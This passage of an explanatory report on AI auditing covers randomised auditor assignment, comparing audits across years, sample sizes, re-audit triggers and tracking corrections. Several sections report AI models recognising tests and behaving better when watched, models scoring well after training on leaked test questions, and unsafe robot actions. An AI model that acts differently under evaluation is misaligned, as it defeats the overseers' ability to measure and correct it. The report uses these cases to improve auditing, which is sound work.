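The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Randomly chosen auditors visited these plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements (called "back-checks"). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

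Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations in response, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have achieved alone.

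Central payment would change less at OpenAI and Anthropic than it did in Gujarat. Transluce isn't taking a fee for its pilot, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. But both organisations depend on companies for access. The equivalent reform would be for a regulator or oversight board to decide what assessors may see, so that a company couldn't reward a friendly assessor with more access.

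Random assignment requires auditors who can do one another's jobs. Goodfire examines the inner workings of models and Transluce reviews tests, so choosing between them at random would often select the wrong team. METR already works with both companies. If it fell out with one of them, that company would know there might be no qualified replacement.

Back-checks are the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and get nearly the same number, but manipulation has no agreed physical measurement. In Google DeepMind's study, experts and the automated judge barely agreed on which replies contained manipulative cues. So if a second checker disagreed with Transluce's count, that wouldn't show that Transluce was dishonest or careless.

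An oversight body could use two partial substitutes. It could slip 50 conversations with obvious manipulation into the transcripts and count how many the assessor found. It could also keep a copy of the model and have a second team repeat some of the tests, which would catch invented or badly recorded results. Neither method would settle the borderline cases. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, makes the related point in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

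The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could shut plants down. Nobody in the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic has comparable power. More truthful reports might still embarrass a company into acting, but the Gujarat result gives little reason to expect it.

The danger with Transluce, Apollo and METR is that they report accurately on the small part of the company they were allowed to see, and readers assume the report covers the whole company. The experiment also dealt with auditors who wrote down false numbers, but there is no sign that these three would do that.

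The Gujarat trial is probably a better guide to the EU's compulsory audits of platforms such as TikTok, where the platform hires and pays an accountancy firm and a regulator can impose large fines. The European Commission could assign those firms at random, pay them from a levy on the platforms and have its own staff repeat some of the tests. The 2025 round covered only 23 platforms and search engines, so a similar trial there could detect only a very large effect, and the Commission would have to base its decision largely on the Indian evidence.

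## Repeating an audit as systems, users and values change

Even an honest auditor with good access can misread the difference between two audits. If a chatbot scores lower this year than last, it may have become worse, or the auditor may have applied a stricter standard or tested it on different people.

A different standard can reverse an audit's verdict even when the system stays the same. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because its false alarm rate differed by race. The developer replied that the software was fair by another definition, under which a given risk score should mean the same thing for every group.

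### A changed system or a changed standard

In an invented example, a pension chatbot scored 90 out of 100 last year on a standard that forbids using guilt or false urgency. This year the provider has switched to a new model, and the standard also forbids flattery. The auditor scores the new version on both standards. It gets 86 on this year's, an apparent loss of 4 points, but 94 on last year's.

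| | Last year's standard | This year's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's chatbot | 90 | ? |
| This year's chatbot | 94 | 86 |

The chatbot's score rose 4 points on the old standard, from 90 to 94. Switching to the stricter standard lowered it by 8 points, to 86, so the reported score fell by 4.

The auditor should also fill the empty cell by scoring last year's chatbot on this year's standard. If it scores 82, the new version is 4 points better on both standards. If it scores 78, the new version is 8 points better on the new standard, compared with 4 on the old one. If it scores 88, the new version is 2 points worse on the new standard, perhaps because it stopped making customers feel guilty and started flattering them. Since the improvement can depend on the standard, the auditor should publish all four scores.

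Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, shows the difficulty in practice. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) treats this as a deterioration, but the researchers had added indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the changes included deliberately "raising the bar". Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Adding companies can't explain that fall, but the new indicators might explain some of it. Scoring the companies' 2024 disclosures on the 2025 indicators would show how much.

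METR did something like this when it revised its main test of AI ability. The test estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how it expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated new time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had already tested. On the old tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was about 26 times as long as that of an early version of GPT-4. On the new tasks it was about 61 times as long. Comparing GPT-4's old result with GPT-5's new one would have given a ratio of 40, which is wrong for either set of tasks. (The margins of error on all these figures are wide.)

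METR also switched to different testing software and checked the effect separately by running the old tasks in both programs. Two of the five models it compared did significantly better with the old software. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its statistical model had cut recent models' results by up to 20% and changed earlier models' results less. An auditor who corrects a calculation should therefore recalculate the old results too.

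### Anchors and a stable panel

An anchor is an old model, question set or scoring guide that the auditor keeps unchanged so that results from different years can be compared. Old models are the hardest to keep. METR left some models out of its new estimates because they were no longer publicly available, and OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Before the first audit, the auditor should get the company to agree to keep a working copy of the whole chatbot, including its instructions and filters. If that is impossible, saved replies are the next best option. The auditor can apply a new scoring guide to them but can't find out how the old chatbot would have answered new questions.

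Question sets also become less useful over time. Newer models already score close to the maximum on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, so it can detect little further improvement. Customers also start asking about things that last year's questions don't cover. A reasonable compromise is to replace perhaps a quarter of the questions each year and report results for the old and new questions separately.

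For decades, American education officials have had to distinguish real changes in pupils' performance from changes caused by revising a test. Reading scores on a national test appeared to fall steeply between 1984 and 1986, partly because the test itself had changed (Zwick, 1992). When officials revised the long-running version of that test in 2004, they randomly assigned pupils to the old version or the new one.

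The *2004 Bridge Study*, by the US government's education statistics agency (NCES), reports that nine-year-olds scored lower on a revised test than on the old version. The revised test made allowances for pupils with disabilities or limited English, so it included pupils the old one would have left out. This change, not the new questions, explains the lower scores.

Changes in who takes part can also mislead an audit of a chatbot. An auditor who asks the public to judge replies therefore needs a panel recruited in the same way each year, with the same mix of people. Some members should return each year and rate a few dozen saved replies again. If their average rating of an affectionate reply rises from 40 to 55, their values or their way of using the scale must have changed, because the reply is the same. Returning members may become practised at the task, and comparing them with newcomers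 helps to detect that.

Persuasion trials also need an anchor, such as last year's chatbot, because users change. Suppose that chatbot moved participants' opinions by 8 points last year but moves this year's participants by only 4, while the new version moves them by 7. The new version is 3 points more persuasive than the old one, but without retesting the old one, the provider could conclude that its chatbot had become slightly less persuasive. People have become harder to persuade, perhaps because they have learned to distrust chatbots, or because a stock market crash has put them off risky funds.

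### How many people a repeated trial needs

Persuasion effects are often only a few points, so changes in them are smaller still and expensive to detect. Suppose the auditor runs a randomised trial each year, with a new control group each time, and wants to know whether the chatbot's effect has changed by 2 percentage points. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 4*σ*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

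Here *δ* is the change the auditor wants to detect, and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size if it is real. With a standard deviation of 25 points, *n* is 4 × 625 × 7.84 / 4, or 4,900 people. Two groups of that size in each of two years require 19,600 people.

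This formula adapts the usual one for comparing two groups, given in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, by replacing the 2 with a 4. The number doubles because the audit compares the effects from two years, and each effect is a difference between two group averages, so chance affects four averages instead of two.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, explains why comparing effects between years takes far more people than most expect. In the pension example, the auditor could detect a 4-point effect in a single year with about 1,225 people. Detecting a 2-point change in that effect between two years would take 16 times as many.

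The auditor can reduce the number of participants needed by asking for people's opinions both before and after the conversation. Someone who starts at 85 will probably finish fairly near 85 whatever the chatbot writes, so much of the variation in final scores comes from where people started. Adjusting statistically for the starting scores removes this variation. If the starting and final scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number falls to (1 − *ρ*²) times the original. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 0.36 × 4,900, or about 1,800 people per group and 7,100 in all.

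Subtracting each person's first score from their last is less reliable than adjusting for the first score. Clifton, Birks and Clifton (2018), in *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*, show that the number of people a trial needs depends on whether it uses subtraction, adjustment or the final scores alone. If the correlation between first and last scores is 0.8, subtraction would require about 1,960 people per group, nearly as few as adjustment. At 0.4 it would require 5,880, more than using the final scores alone. The auditor should estimate the correlation from a pilot or from last year's data, because too high a guess would leave the trial too small.

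If the auditor keeps the old chatbot, the audit needs even fewer participants, because the auditor can randomly assign this year's participants to the old version or the new one and compare the two groups directly. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes 2,450 people per group. With the adjustment, it takes about 900 per group, or 1,800 in total instead of 7,100. Comparing the versions in the same year also rules out changes in the public as an explanation for any difference. The auditor would still need a control group to measure how persuasive either version is compared with no persuasion.

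### When to audit again

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as that part tends to change. This leads to three kinds of review, which the pension provider could use as follows:

| Review | When it happens | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Every six or twelve months | Who approves changes, how staff handle complaints, whether managers heed warnings |
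| Triggered | After a new release or a serious incident | The full set of tests, with the old chatbot as a comparison |
| Continuous | All the time, by software | The share of replies that use guilt, and how often the chatbot mentions the riskier fund |

The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are scheduled reviews. An incident such as OpenAI's withdrawal, in April 2025, of an update that made ChatGPT too flattering should trigger an extra review.

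A yearly review alone can't keep up with current releases. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. An auditor who finished a report in early September would have had three more sets of models or updates to consider within eleven weeks.

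Continuous monitoring finds problems faster but produces false alarms. Vadlamani and colleagues recommend treating it as a statistical problem, in which the auditor uses incomplete and noisy evidence to estimate the risk that a system is breaking a rule. If the pension provider's software ran a test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the chatbot never changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. A stricter alert threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but staff would notice some real problems later.

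Brundage and colleagues want each finding to carry expiry conditions, which can be quite specific. An auditor might find that the chatbot uses guilt in fewer than 2% of replies, provided that it runs on a named model, follows the instructions dated 1 March and serves customers only through the website. If the provider added a voice version for telephone customers, the finding would not cover it. The provider would tell the auditor about such changes in advance, and the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed them. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

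It is difficult to decide which changes are large enough to require a new audit, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on this for AI. If every change invalidated the audit, even a corrected spelling mistake, the provider would never have a valid one. One solution would be to run a short set of anchor questions after each change, and order a full review if the score moves by more than an agreed amount. The score should be compared with that of the version the auditor last examined in full. Otherwise, ten small changes could add up to a large one without triggering a review.

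### What can spoil the comparison

Published test prompts, such as those from Anthropic's political test, can end up in a new model's training data, so the model may score well because it has seen the questions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on auditors' private questions without consent. They also suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive material that would later show whether a model had trained on the test. An auditor can also keep half the questions secret. If last year's model did equally well on both halves but this year's does much better on the public half, the public score is probably inflated.

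A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra had.

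Comparing audits from different years is harder when a system can detect a test and change its behaviour. Suppose two versions of a pension chatbot both use guilt in 10% of ordinary replies, but in only 4% when they detect a test. If the old version never detects the test and the new one does so half the time, the auditor will measure 10% for the old version and 7% for the new one. The provider could then report a 30% reduction, even though customers would encounter guilt as often as before.

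The evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on controlling robots, including in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. The more obviously dangerous tasks may have been easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse, which would explain some of the gap. In one episode, a model noted that it was probably in a test, guessed that it was supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it.

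The developers of one recent model compare how often it mentions being tested in safety tests with how often it does so in real use. A much higher rate in the tests suggests that the tests look artificial. But a model may recognise a test without ever mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that what models learn about tests in training may make them act more safely without their mentioning it.

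No single check is likely to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found at least three forms of awareness that were only weakly related, so a model could do poorly on one measure of test recognition and well on another. The best protection is probably to compare test results with a random sample of real conversations every year. If the tests show an improvement and the real conversations don't, the auditor should rely on the conversations.

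Graders change too, which is one reason that OpenAI's scores from different system cards are hard to compare. An auditor who adopts a new grader should also use it to score a sample of last year's replies. If the new grader detects guilt in 9% of those replies and the old one detected it in 6%, the auditor should not attribute a rise of that size to the chatbot.

Users also adapt, both to the chatbot and to the audit. Customers who notice that the chatbot always recommends the riskier fund may stop asking about funds. The monitoring software would then record fewer recommendations, even though the chatbot was as biased as before. The auditor should therefore report both how often customers ask about funds and how the chatbot responds.

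### Turning a finding into a correction

An audit can identify a problem without making anyone responsible for fixing it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how the parts of AI systems work together. Nearly two-thirds described several kinds of participants sharing the work, usually without making clear who was responsible for the outcome. Only 6.9% examined whether anyone had clear authority to make decisions, such as what to fix.

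Each finding should therefore have a named owner, a deadline, a retest and a public record. For the pension chatbot, an entry might look like this:

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The chatbot uses guilt in 6% of replies, and the limit is 2% |
| Owner | The head of customer products, who has the power to take the chatbot offline |
| Deadline | 30 days, after which the chatbot may not discuss transfers until it passes |
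| Retest | The auditor repeats the original 500 test conversations and adds 500 new ones |
| Public record | The finding, the provider's reply and the dated result of the retest |

The owner needs the authority to delay a release. An engineer who can only rewrite the instructions would have little chance of meeting the deadline if managers wanted to launch first.

The retest should use new conversations, because a company that knows which ones its chatbot failed could fix only those. It should also cover the other forbidden techniques, since a chatbot that stops using guilt might start inventing deadlines. The auditor should test the finished product rather than the model alone. Davis and colleagues found that many audits overlooked this distinction.

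A recent test of biological safeguards shows how quickly a developer can correct a model. The nonprofit SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. With some of the product's safeguards switched off, an early version had rarely refused requests for help evading screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the same test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December.

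The versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the public was never exposed to this fault in the form SecureBio tested. Readers can still see what went wrong, what OpenAI changed and what happened in the retest. Checking a correction to a manipulative chatbot would probably take longer, because auditors would have to run new conversations with people to find out whether it had become less persuasive as well as more polite.

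Auditors should also publish corrections to their audits. OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to its report on GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing the report, it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could eventually run a public tracker, updated after important changes, that shows each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. The tracker would be more useful if it also listed unresolved findings and missed deadlines. The next auditor could then begin with the problems the company had promised to fix, and the company could not remove those problems from the record by changing auditors.
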